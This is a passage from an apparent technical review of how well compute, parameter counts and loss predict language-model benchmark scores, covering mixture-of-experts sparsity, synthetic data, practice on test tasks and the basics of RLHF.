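The compute estimates based on active and total parameters differ by a factor of 20. Gerke's *Large 4*, a launch report for the German site Hardwareluxx, gives about 49 billion active parameters, which would make the active-parameter estimate 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the factor 21. The disagreement over the active count changes the estimate far less than the choice between active and total parameters.

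Only the first figure estimates training compute, but it is easy to use the second by mistake when a dataset has a single column for parameters. Suppose a predictor fitted on dense models is a sigmoid from 0 to 1 that rises by 1.5 logits for every tenfold increase in compute. A factor of 20 is 1.3 tenfold steps, or about 2 logits, so a predicted score of 50% with the correct compute becomes 88% with the wrong figure.

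Entering the correct compute removes this error but leaves a smaller one in the opposite direction. At every compute budget that Abnar and colleagues tried, sparser models reached a lower pretraining loss. The idle parameters let the model store more without adding FLOPs, and the compute saved on each token can be used to train on more tokens. The compute that trains Large 4 on 20 trillion tokens would train a dense model of the same total size on only about 1 trillion. A curve fitted on dense models will therefore tend to predict too low a score for an MoE model, even with the right value of C.

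The advantage of MoE models over dense ones depends on the amount of training data. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) reports that very small MoE models, with 10 million active parameters, did worse than dense models after 200 million training tokens but better after 4 billion. Therefore, no fixed multiplier can convert an MoE model's compute into the equivalent for a dense model.

### Factual knowledge follows total size

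Some predictors use size directly. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) fits accuracy on factual questions to the logarithm of model size, separately for 52 dense models and 41 MoE models. With N in billions of parameters, the line for dense models is

accuracy ≈ 0.245 + 0.151·log₁₀ N.

For Mistral Large 4, this line for dense models predicts 70% from the total size and 50% from the active size. The line fitted to MoE models by total size has an intercept of 0.282 and a slope of 0.145, and predicts 72%. So on this kind of test, a forecaster could use the dense-model line with the total size and expect an error of about two points. Using the active size would give an error of more than 20 points. These figures are illustrations, because they use no actual result for Large 4. The dense models in the data are also mostly small, so their line has to extend far beyond most of the data.

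The fit is also looser for MoE models. Size accounts for 88% of the variance among dense models, but only 67% among MoE models when measured by total parameters and 41% when measured by active ones. A single line fitted to all the models has a slope of 0.159, which is steeper than the slope for either group, because the MoE models are mostly large and score slightly higher for their size. Part of this difference in architecture therefore appears as an effect of size.

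*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) also puts MoE models closer to their total size, using a different kind of measurement. It trains small classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. Two of the MoE models it covers have related dense models for comparison. Judged by the classifiers' error, each was equivalent to a dense model somewhat smaller than its total size and much larger than its active size. The comparison covers only two MoE models, and classifier error isn't a benchmark score.

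### Memory and reasoning in Mixture of Parrots

Total size predicts other skills less well. Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) drew the contrast between memory and reasoning in *Mixture of Parrots*. They proved theorems about single-layer transformers, tested the same ideas on artificial tasks, and then trained language models and ran them on ordinary benchmarks.

Their reasoning theorem is about determining whether a network of points has a path of exactly two steps from the start to the destination. To do this, the model has to combine the connections at the start with those at the destination. Attention must fit this information into a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. The experts come after attention, so they can't recover anything that didn't fit. The task therefore requires a minimum width, and adding experts doesn't lower it.

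An MoE model is at a disadvantage against a dense model with the same total size because it is narrower. Parameters grow with the square of the width, so spreading them over K experts reduces the width by a factor of √K. With 64 experts, the model is an eighth as wide. Jelassi and colleagues show that once K exceeds roughly (log N)², where N is the input length, the MoE model is too narrow for the task, while the dense model can still solve it.

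For memory, the task is to learn n arbitrary yes-or-no labels. There are 2ⁿ possible sets of labels, and W parameters with c bits each can represent at most 2^(cW) functions, so a dense model needs on the order of n parameters, all of them active. An MoE model needs about as many in total, but its router can divide the examples among the experts. With a suitable number of experts, it needs only about √(nm) active parameters, where m is the width. For a million labels and a width of 100, that is about 10,000 active parameters instead of a million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

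The theorems alone are weak evidence about benchmarks, because a real model has many layers and could solve the path problem in stages. But the artificial tasks showed the same contrast in models with 12 layers. In one task, the models memorised phone books of invented names and numbers, with up to 3 million entries. The size of the largest phone book a model could recall with 90% accuracy depended on its total parameters, and an MoE model with 42 million active parameters beat a dense model with ten times as many. In the other task, the models had to find the shortest path through networks of 50 points that they had not seen before. Extra experts helped little, and accuracy rose with the number of active parameters.

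For the benchmark experiment, Jelassi and colleagues trained dense models and MoE models with 20 layers. The MoE models had between 8 and 64 experts, or 256 in one case, and used two per token. One set of models learned from about 65 billion tokens of general text and another from about as much mathematics. The results, averaged over each group of benchmarks, were:

| Benchmarks | MoE against dense at equal total size |
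|---|---|
| Five on world knowledge, such as TriviaQA | about the same |
| Nine on commonsense, such as HellaSwag | MoE worse |
| Five on mathematics, such as GSM8K | MoE worse |

A predictor that uses total size would thus be roughly right about an MoE model's knowledge but would overestimate its reasoning. This comparison puts MoE models at a disadvantage because they use far less compute than dense models of the same total size, so it doesn't imply that a developer with a fixed budget would get better reasoning from a dense model.

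Jelassi and colleagues also compared accuracy on problems from the mathematics training data with accuracy on similar test problems. Above 159 million parameters, the gap between the two was larger for MoE models. This suggests that the MoE models had memorised more of the training problems, although every model had seen each problem only once.

### Later experiments on sparsity

Nakamura and colleagues confirmed the contrast and found that extra experts can lower scores on some benchmarks, whereas in Jelassi and colleagues' results they had only stopped helping. Nakamura and colleagues trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer, 2 to 16 of them active, all on the same 125 billion tokens. As they added experts without changing the number of active parameters, the pretraining loss kept falling and scores on TriviaQA and HellaSwag kept rising. On GSM8K and GSM-Plus, two sets of school mathematics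 problems, scores rose at first and then fell. Two programming benchmarks showed the same reversal in models trained mainly on code.

The turning point depended on the amount of data per parameter. Accuracy in mathematics was highest at about 20 training tokens per total parameter, or about 6 billion parameters for 125 billion tokens. In larger models, each expert is probably trained on too little data to learn procedures well, though it still provides room for facts. At the same number of tokens per parameter, models with more active experts were better at reasoning. Nakamura and colleagues used a fixed amount of data and acknowledge that more data could shift the best design towards sparser models.

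They ruled out some simpler explanations for the reversal. It remained when they removed the training material derived from GSM8K, when they applied reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, and when they used the most common of 128 answers from each model. There were two partial exceptions. With eight active experts, taking still more answers gradually reduced the decline. Reinforcement learning also gave somewhat different trends in the models trained without the GSM8K material.

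*DECO* (2026) describes an MoE design that avoids the disadvantage on commonsense tests. With about 20% of its routed experts active, it matched dense models of the same total size, trained on the same number of tokens, at four sizes from 0.11 to 1.18 billion parameters. The MoE models were trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, twice the ratio at which Nakamura and colleagues' models peaked, and were much less sparse than a model that uses 4 of 128 experts. The tests did not include mathematics.

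### Models with equal loss

Predictors that convert pretraining loss into a score don't need a measure of model size. They work only if models with equal loss have equal skill, and three of these research groups tested that assumption across different levels of sparsity.

| Experiment | Knowledge tests at equal loss | Other tests at equal loss |
|---|---|---|
| Jelassi and colleagues | MoE better than dense | commonsense and mathematics about the same |
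| Abnar and colleagues | no effect of sparsity | sparser models worse at reading comprehension, no effect on commonsense |
| Nakamura and colleagues | no effect of sparsity | sparser models worse at mathematics |

The results differ on which scores sparsity changes, but in all of them it improves knowledge relative to some other skill. The difference may come from the text used to measure loss. If that text contains many facts, a sparse model's better memory already lowers its loss, so a dense model with the same loss must be better at something else.

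Researchers also don't always agree on which category a benchmark belongs to. Nakamura and colleagues treat HellaSwag as a memory test, but Jelassi and colleagues treat it as commonsense reasoning. A forecaster should check how a benchmark responds to sparsity before classifying it.

The relation between loss and reasoning depends on training settings as well as sparsity. In models with 16 experts, Nakamura and colleagues found that lower learning rates (which make each training step change the parameters less) and smaller starting weights gave better reasoning at the same loss, with little effect on knowledge. Two models with identical architectures can therefore differ in reasoning at the same loss, as a sparse model and a denser one can.

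### Do benchmarks correlate differently in MoE models?

There is strong evidence that predictions from size fail for MoE models. The compute example is simple arithmetic, several groups have run controlled experiments, and the fit to 93 models matches their results on factual knowledge. But the problem affects only predictors that use size or compute as an input. The Epoch index uses neither, and the observational scaling laws of Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto give each model family its own efficiency, which accounts for an overall advantage in compute.

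Those methods would be less accurate if MoE also changed how benchmark scores move together. The best evidence that it does is again Nakamura and colleagues' experiment, in which models differ only in the number of experts. As that number grows, TriviaQA and GSM8K scores rise together up to a point and then move in opposite directions. The ratio of total to active parameters would then act as a new latent factor. This ratio is 1 in every dense model, so a predictor fitted on dense models would overestimate a very sparse model's mathematics score from its knowledge score.

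It is much less certain that the effect is large enough to notice among released models. These differ in compute, data and post-training as well as in sparsity, and most of those differences raise or lower all scores together. Testing this claim requires comparing the correlations between benchmarks in released dense models with those in released MoE models, and none of the experiments described here does this.

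*MobileMoE* (2026) comes closest. It compares two MoE models and six dense models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, and the MoE models' advantage was largest on knowledge and reading tests. The knowledge result fits the other findings, but the reading result seems to conflict with the weaker reading comprehension that Abnar and colleagues found. The two may not actually conflict, because Abnar and colleagues compared models with equal loss, while *MobileMoE* compares finished models from several developers. Those developers also used different training data, which in other experiments affects such relations more than architecture does.

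### Using both sizes and the amount of data

If the trouble comes from using one number for two sizes, a predictor that includes both sizes and the number of training tokens should do better. For pretraining loss, it does. Abnar and colleagues proposed the formula

loss = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + d/((1 − S)^δ·N^γ) + e,

where N is the total number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and S the sparsity. The first two terms and the constant e are the usual scaling law for dense models. The third term depends on the active share, 1 − S, and the fourth lets the effect of that share vary with total size. Active parameters need no term of their own, because N and 1 − S together roughly determine them.

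They left models with 98% sparsity out of the fit, then used them to help test the formula's predictions. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) fits the same formula, with a slightly different definition of sparsity, to a new set of models. It holds out the models with the most active parameters to test extrapolation to larger models, and reports tight fits. So the loss of an MoE model is about as predictable as that of a dense model, provided the forecaster knows all three inputs.

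On knowledge and commonsense tests this should largely close the gap, since Abnar and colleagues found that loss predicts those scores equally well at any sparsity. Mathematics scores also depend on sparsity at a given loss, so predicting the loss is not enough. Nakamura and colleagues' results follow a regular pattern in active compute and tokens per total parameter, which suggests that the same three inputs could predict mathematics scores too. However, they did not fit a formula to the pattern and test it on held-out models. Even with such a formula, some error would remain because of the effect of the learning rate.

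The peak in the small models may not apply directly to much larger ones. With the assumed 20 trillion tokens, Mistral Large 4 would have 19 tokens per total parameter, almost exactly where the small models did best in mathematics, and about 385 per active parameter. It is unknown whether the best ratio is still near 20 at that size. Many closed models can't be compared this way because their developers publish neither count.

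## Synthetic training data and practice on test tasks

The formula C ≈ 6ND includes the number of training tokens but not their content. Two developers can train the same architecture with the same compute and get very different scores if one uses ordinary web pages and the other adds millions of worked mathematics problems. A compute curve predicts the same score for both models. Predicting one benchmark from another can also fail if the added text raises only one of the two scores.

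### How developers make synthetic data

Synthetic data is training text that a language model has written or rewritten. Developers can prompt a model (the generator) to rephrase an existing document, such as a web page, more clearly or as questions and answers. The facts then come mostly from the document and the wording from the generator. Developers can also prompt a generator to write textbook-style lessons and exercises on chosen subjects, using what it learned in training. Microsoft's Phi models, first released in 2023, made this approach well known. In distillation, a stronger model (the teacher) solves problems, and the developer trains another model (the student) on the answers, often including all the intermediate steps.

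Some methods fall between these. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) describes SynthLLM, which turns ordinary pretraining documents into training data for mathematical reasoning. The method was motivated by concern that good human-written text is running out.

Synthetic data can raise some scores more than others at equal compute. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10 trillion tokens of web text, of which 0.1%, or 10 billion tokens, are worked mathematics problems. If the developer replaces 3% of the whole corpus with synthetic mathematics problems, the model trains on about 310 billion tokens of mathematics, 31 times as many as before, and on only 3% less of everything else. The numbers of parameters and tokens are unchanged, so C is the same. One would expect a much higher score in mathematics and hardly any change on a history test.

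Synthetic text can also copy the format of a test. Most benchmarks consist of short, self-contained questions with one correct answer, and ordinary web pages contain few of those. A developer who generates synthetic questions and answers gives the new model a lot of practice with this format, whatever the subject.

In distillation, the student's training compute excludes the compute used to train the teacher and generate its answers, so a small student can score well above the level its own compute would suggest.

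### Training data shifts the relation between losses

Researchers can directly measure how much the training text matters compared with architecture and other settings. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. They trained small Llama and Mamba models with 59 to 420 million parameters and added published models with up to 20 billion. Llama is a standard transformer, while Mamba is a state-space model, a very different design that replaces attention with a running summary of the text so far.

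For each checkpoint they measured the loss on general text and the loss on nine benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag. On the benchmarks they counted only the tokens of the correct answer. The two losses followed a shifted power law,

L_test ≈ K·(L_val − E_val)^κ + E_test.

Here L_val is the loss on general text and L_test is the loss on the correct answers. E_val and E_test are the losses that would remain after unlimited training on the same corpus, K sets the scale of the curve, and κ sets its bend. Mayilvahanan and colleagues then changed one setting at a time, such as the architecture or the training text, and checked whether the new checkpoints fell on the old curve.

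Their largest models, compared after about 8 billion training tokens each, show the pattern well. FineWeb-Edu is web text filtered for educational value, C4 is more general web text, and The Pile is a mixture of sources, used here without its copyrighted parts.

| Training text | Architecture | General text (average loss) | MMLU answers | HellaSwag answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 2.24 | 3.02 |
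| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 2.14 | 3.01 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 5.33 | 2.95 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 5.04 | 2.94 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.46 | 3.26 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.51 | 3.23 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and on C4 have the same average loss on general text, but their losses on the correct answers to MMLU are 2.24 and 5.33, respectively. A single curve that predicts MMLU results from average loss on general text will therefore be wrong for at least one of them. A single correction for "better data" would not work either, because the C4 model is slightly ahead on HellaSwag. Llama and Mamba models trained on the same text are close to each other in every column.

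Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the effect of each change as the area between the old and new curves, over losses from 0 to 2 bits per byte (a unit that can be compared across models that split text into tokens differently). Changing the training text gave an area of 0.22, an average gap of 0.11 bits per byte. Changing the architecture, the model size, the length of text the model processes at once, or the training algorithm's settings gave 0.02. Even removing duplicate documents from The Pile moved the curve a little.

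None of the models was a mixture-of-experts model. Mayilvahanan and colleagues argue that other architectures are unlikely to change the relation much, since Llama, GPT and Mamba cover the main designs. But in all the sparsity experiments by Jelassi, Abnar and Nakamura and their respective colleagues, models with equal loss and different sparsity had different strengths, which is evidence against that argument. The effect of sparsity may still be small compared with that of data, but the two sets of experiments use different measures, so they don't show whether it is.

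Findings about the learning rate also conflict. In *LLMs on the Line*, it made no visible difference to the curves for Llama and Mamba, but Nakamura and colleagues found that it affected reasoning at equal loss. Both results could be correct, because none of the nine benchmarks in *LLMs on the Line* is a mathematics test and Nakamura and colleagues used only MoE models.

### Smooth losses and irregular scores

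Smooth curves for more than 6,000 checkpoints seem hard to reconcile with the results of Lourie and colleagues, who looked at 46 tasks from an earlier set of experiments. Only 18 of the tasks (39%) followed a simple law, with scores improving steadily as loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to fit, or showed no trend.

Much of the difference comes from what the researchers measured. Mayilvahanan and colleagues predicted the loss on correct answers, while Lourie and colleagues looked at task scores, which are usually accuracies. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question a probability of 10% and a wrong answer 30%. If more training raises the correct answer to 20% and leaves the wrong one at 30%, the loss on the correct answer falls a lot, but the model still picks the wrong one and its accuracy doesn't change. The same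 thing happened in *LLMs on the Line*, where a Mamba model trained on FineWeb-Edu never did better than guessing on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, even though its loss there followed the power law closely.

Averaging also helps. The main comparisons in *LLMs on the Line* use the mean loss over several benchmarks, so irregularities in individual tasks partly cancel out. A forecaster who needs the score on a single benchmark doesn't get that benefit.

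The two groups agree that data is important. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another large corpus. When they measured loss on C4, both sets of models followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When they measured loss on a collection of code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models appeared much better at a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the same switch reversed which corpus looked better. The relation between loss and benchmark score therefore depends on the text used to measure loss as well as the training text. This is a particular problem for synthetic data because a developer who measures loss on text resembling the synthetic data will see a larger improvement than one who measures it on ordinary web pages.

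Small differences in procedure can also matter. Lourie and colleagues found that trends looked different on three of the ten tasks that two research groups had both used. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one group's results but improved smoothly in the other's, where the questions had more answer options. BoolQ scores showed no trend in one group's results because that group's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

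The 39% figure probably underestimates how often prediction can work, because it counts only tasks that fit a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. A sudden jump counts as a failure, but a sigmoid can describe a jump quite well if some of the models have already passed it. It is fair to conclude that forecasters have to check each benchmark separately, and that a curve from one body of training text doesn't apply to another.

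### Controlled experiments with synthetic text

The corpora in *LLMs on the Line* came from human-written sources, so its results are only indirect evidence about the effect of synthetic text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), a Meta paper, tests that effect directly with more than 1,000 models trained under the same protocol on natural web text, rephrased text, generated textbooks, and mixtures of these.

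Models trained only on text that a language model had rephrased learned no faster than models trained on web pages. Those trained only on synthetic textbook-style text had notably higher losses in many subject areas, especially when training data was limited. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same validation loss (the loss on text held back from training) 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. The best share of rephrased text varied with model size and the amount of data, but settled at around 30%. Generators with more than about 8 billion parameters did not necessarily produce better training text than generators of that size.

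The speed-up is large enough to make a prediction from compute much too low. The hypothetical predictor from the discussion of MoE models adds 1.5 logits for every tenfold increase in compute. If a model gets 5 to 10 times as much out of its compute as the models in the data, it gains 1 to 1.5 logits, and a predicted score of 50% should have been between 74% and 82%. This assumes that validation loss affects the score in the same way for both kinds of training text. That assumption is doubtful because the curves relating loss to score moved so far between natural corpora, so a forecaster who corrects only the compute estimate may still be using the wrong curve.

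Forecasters also have no standard correction for synthetic data. If they know only that a developer used some, they can't tell whether to expect a large gain, no gain or a loss. The effect depends on the type of text, its share of the mixture and the total amount of data, and developers often don't disclose these details.

### Test questions and practice questions

Training text can resemble a benchmark in two ways. Contamination means that the training data contains the benchmark's own questions or close copies of them. Training on the test task means that the data contains material of the same kind, such as other four-option questions or other school mathematics problems, but not the test questions.

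Contamination helps a model with the leaked questions and little else, while practice on the task helps with any question of the same kind, including those written after training ended. Testing a model on new questions can therefore reveal contamination but not practice.

GSM1k, a set of problems that Scale AI commissioned in 2024, is a well-known test of this sort. Its writers tried to match GSM8K in style and difficulty, so a model that had learned general methods should score about the same on both. Some model families, including Phi, scored several points lower on GSM1k, which suggests that they had partly memorised GSM8K or text very close to it. The strongest models of the time showed little or no drop, which is evidence against heavy memorisation. They could still have trained on many similar problems, since such training would raise both scores.

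An earlier paper, *Task Contamination* (2023), compares each model's performance on datasets published before and after its training data was collected. Models did better on the older datasets by a statistically significant margin. The newer datasets were apparently no harder, because a model fine-tuned on each task did no worse on them. (Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples.) But developers have had more time to collect both the questions in older datasets and similar ones, so comparing by date can't separate contamination from practice.

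Developers now often check for contamination themselves. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check that compares the full instructions for 1,535 agent training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including three versions of Terminal-Bench. It searches for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. Such a check can rule out copied questions, but it isn't meant to predict how much practice on the 1,535 tasks will raise the score on a benchmark of similar tasks.

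### Newer and older models at equal compute

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much practice on the test task contributes to scores. They don't regard such practice as cheating. Some of it is deliberate, as when the developers of Qwen and Olmo 1.7 added instructions and answers to their pretraining data. It can also be indirect, as when the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their pretraining mixtures partly by comparing the benchmark scores they produced. This tends to select mixtures with more text that resembles the benchmarks.

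They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023, around the time when technical reports began to mention these practices. They then fitted

accuracy = r + α·max(0, log C − c_e) + θ·New,

where r is the score from guessing, c_e is the point on the compute scale at which scores start to rise, and α is the slope after that point. New is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones, so θ is the average advantage of newer models at equal compute. It came to 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K. A compute curve fitted to the older models would thus have predicted scores that were too low by about these amounts.

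They next fine-tuned all 56 models on the same task data. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions. Each model went through the data three times, which took little compute compared with pretraining. Afterwards the difference between newer and older models on both benchmarks was small and not statistically significant. The older models, some of which had previously scored no better than guessing, had improved a lot, while the newer ones had improved little.

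#### Recreating the gap

A gap that closes after fine-tuning could have several explanations, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also tried to produce one deliberately. Using only the older models, they fine-tuned a copy of each on the task data. The copies outperformed the originals by a similar but slightly larger margin than the newer models had. When the researchers further fine-tuned both groups on the task, the advantage disappeared again.

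Another check used a classifier trained to tell older from newer models using only their compute and accuracy. On GSM8K it was right 73.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the older models had first practised on 64,000 examples, the classifier's accuracy fell to 52.5%. The results also held with the cut-off date between older and newer models set at September 2023 or January 2024.

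The most informative experiment changed the format of the test questions. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag usually come in a "cloze" format, in which the harness shows the question alone and checks which full answer the model gives the highest probability. In MMLU, the prompt lists the options and the model answers with a letter. Newer models had no significant advantage on ARC-Challenge or HellaSwag in the cloze format. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions in the style of MMLU, newer models had a large advantage, roughly the same as on MMLU itself. The advantage on MMLU disappeared when the researchers converted its questions to the cloze format.

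Memorised test questions can't easily explain this, since the questions were the same in both formats. The newer models had mainly become better at answering multiple-choice questions, and didn't clearly know more than older models with the same compute. Practice had changed the relation between compute and MMLU scores, but not the relation between compute and cloze test scores.

#### The gap that remained on harder tests

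On five harder benchmarks, the newer models again had a significant advantage at equal compute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reused the models they had already fine-tuned for MMLU and GSM8K and added no practice material designed for the new tests. The earlier fine-tuning reduced the advantage on all five, but by very different amounts.

| Benchmark | Newer models' advantage after the same fine-tuning | Statistically significant? |
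|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | at most 0.2 points | no |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | at most 0.2 points | no |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 1.5 points, down 40% | no |
| MMLU-Pro | 2.4 points, down 19% | yes |
| MATH Level 5 (competition problems) | above 1 point, down 33% | yes |

The gaps on MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5 may remain because the practice material didn't closely match those tests. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, while most of the practice questions had four, so the models had little training in answering with letters after D. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues removed six wrong options from every question, the gap shrank from 2.4 points to 1.6 and was no longer statistically significant. That is a modest change, and a gap of 1.6 points may well be real. For MATH Level 5, they suggest the gap remains because the problems use more mathematical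 notation than the practice data, but they didn't test this.

#### How far the results go

The evidence that practice explains nearly all of the newer models' advantage is stronger for MMLU than for GSM8K. In a separate causal analysis, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated that the part of the advantage independent of practice on the task was −0.4 points for MMLU (standard error 0.9) and 0.0 points for GSM8K (standard error 3.2). The GSM8K data are therefore compatible with newer models being up to about six points better or worse for reasons other than practice.

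Practice on test tasks is also hard to separate from skill, because training on 600,000 worked problems teaches a model some mathematics as well as the form of the test. If an older model catches up after such training, a small amount of suitable data was enough to close the gap, but the newer model's ability could still be real. The cloze format provides an independent check for MMLU by removing the answer options from the prompt. GSM8K has no equivalent check because it already requires a written solution.

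The adjustment also assumes that a model with enough practice gains nothing from more. The older models caught up, which is some evidence that they had reached this point. The method can't be used for the many tasks where suitable practice data is expensive or doesn't exist.

### Practice and sudden jumps

Practice on the task can also make a benchmark easier to predict. The older models' MMLU scores stayed near chance until about 10²² FLOPs, then rose sharply. After the models trained on 64,000 practice examples, the rise came at about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, roughly a seventeenth of the compute. A developer could therefore see the trend in much smaller and cheaper models.

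A straight line in the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation in the older models' MMLU scores before practice and 95% after it. Using the cloze format also gave smoother trends, without extra training. Many of the earlier models apparently had some of the required knowledge but couldn't yet use the multiple-choice format, so their scores didn't reflect that knowledge.

This can mislead a forecaster who mixes models with different amounts of practice. Suppose a small model with a lot of practice scores 40% on a four-option test, while a somewhat larger model without practice scores 25%, the level of guessing. A single curve of score against compute would run between them and fit neither. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this problem in three model families. Before the adjustment, Qwen 1.5 looked far better than Llama 2 at equal compute, and all the Pythia models scored at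 the level of guessing. After it, the three families followed very similar trends.

They suggest that practice on test tasks may be the main reason model families differ in efficiency in the observational scaling laws of Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto. If so, a family's efficiency can change as soon as its developer changes the data mixture.

### Giving every model the same practice

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the method to 24 benchmarks and 61 models from six families. They fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's training questions, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. They compared how well the benchmarks agreed on model rankings before and after fine-tuning.

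The study measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.52 without fine-tuning and 0.76 with it. If there are no ties, that means two benchmarks agreed, on average, on about 76% of model pairs before fine-tuning and 88% after. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The largest changes were on tests that had looked like outliers. The average τ between NQ-Open, a test of factual questions, and the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

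Even tests of the same subject had disagreed a good deal. The two mathematics benchmarks had a τ of 0.55 before the models were given the same practice and 0.84 afterward. Much of the earlier disagreement seems to have come from differences in the models' preparation, rather than from the benchmarks requiring different mathematical abilities.

Fine-tuning also changed the number of latent factors. It raised the share of variation in scores explained by the first principal component from 70% to 86% and lowered the second component's share from 13% to 7%. Among the Qwen models alone, the first component's share rose from 74% to 93%. A second factor in a table of published scores can therefore reflect differences in what developers trained for rather than a separate ability. This fits Epoch AI's suggestion that scores move together partly because developers spend on many skills at once.

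Fine-tuning also made loss a better predictor of benchmark rankings. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt measured loss on text from 2025, which was newer than any of the models. The average τ between the models' ranking by loss and their rankings on the benchmarks was 0.48 without fine-tuning and 0.74 with it. Loss measured before fine-tuning predicted benchmark results after fine-tuning better for base models (τ = 0.78) than for instruction-tuned models (τ = 0.51), because instruction tuning tends to raise benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

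This also helps explain why loss can fail to predict benchmark scores. Models with the same loss may have had different amounts of practice on test tasks, and a forecaster who knows only the loss can't detect the difference.

The selection of benchmarks probably makes the improvement look somewhat larger than it would be in general. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt excluded six benchmarks because of problems during fine-tuning, such as more than 20% of the models failing to improve. The models were fairly small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and most of the tests were multiple-choice, so the results are weak evidence of how well scores on long agentic tasks would agree after equal practice.

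### Practice in more recent mathematics models

Many benchmarks have no training questions to practise on. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes another way to prepare each model for the test, using reinforcement learning, which rewards some answers over others. The experiments compare Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model for mathematics, with several models that developers had fine-tuned from it.

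The fine-tuned models scored an average of 27 percentage points higher than the base model when tested directly. After all the models received the same preparation, the gap almost disappeared, and the base model overtook several of the fine-tuned ones. The results for Llama models were similar. A prediction based on the first comparison would have greatly overestimated how much a new training method added to the base model's ability.

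But models trained on the answers of strong teachers could keep an advantage after equal preparation, which suggests that distillation had improved their reasoning, not just their familiarity with the test. A large jump in a benchmark score after a change of data may therefore come mostly from practice, mostly from skill, or from a mixture, and the score alone doesn't show which.

### Predicting the scores that developers publish

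Preparing models equally for a test helps compare them, but forecasters usually want to predict the ordinary published score, which reflects whatever practice the developer provided. Removing the effect of practice would make these predictions worse. The best forecast of an MMLU score is still higher for a newer model than for an older one with equal compute.

A forecaster who predicted MMLU scores from cloze scores on HellaSwag would have underestimated the newer models, because practice raised only the MMLU score. HellaSwag in multiple-choice form should have worked better, since the same practice raised both scores. One benchmark can therefore still predict another in the same format after training data changes, even when compute predicts both less accurately. For the same reason, scores on an old test that developers have spent years training models for may be a poor guide to scores on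 a new kind of test.

Forecasters can seldom measure how much practice on test tasks a new model has had. Developers of closed models rarely publish their data mixtures, and some don't easily allow outsiders to fine-tune their models, so forecasters can't give these models equal preparation before comparing them. Often the only sign that a closed model's scores on familiar formats owe much to practice is a weaker result on an unfamiliar one, but a weakness in the skill itself would produce the same result.

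## RLHF and the link between base-model and chat-model scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people prefer. It adds so little compute that it hardly changes a prediction from a compute curve. OpenAI made an early RLHF model, InstructGPT, from its base model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports 60 petaflop/s-days of compute for training the largest InstructGPT, against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. On the hypothetical curve that rises 1.5 logits for every tenfold increase in compute, that extra 1.6% raises the predicted score by about 0.01 logits. Some of the model's scores changed very little, but its score on one test of truthfulness rose by more than 40 points.

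### How RLHF works

For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine model answers to the same prompt. Each ranking gives pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, so ranking nine answers produces 36 pairs.

A second model, the reward model, learns from these pairs to give each answer a number r. Its loss on a pair is

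loss = −ln σ(r_preferred − r_rejected).

If the reward model gives two answers rewards of 2 and 1, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability σ(1), or 73%. The loss is 0.31 if the person prefers the first answer and 1.31 if they prefer the second. The reward model in these experiments correctly predicted 72% of the choices of the contractors it had learned from and 70% of other contractors' choices. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so there was little room for improvement.

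In the last step, the language model answers new prompts and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes answers with high rewards more likely. The quantity it maximises is

r(x, y) − β·ln(π(y|x) / π_start(y|x)),

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_start is the same probability before this step. The second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which limits how far the language model can exploit mistakes in the reward model. With β = 0.02, an answer that has become 100 times as likely loses 0.09 of its reward. Ouyang and colleagues got the best human ratings with β between about 0.01 and 0.02, and poor ones with 0 or 2.

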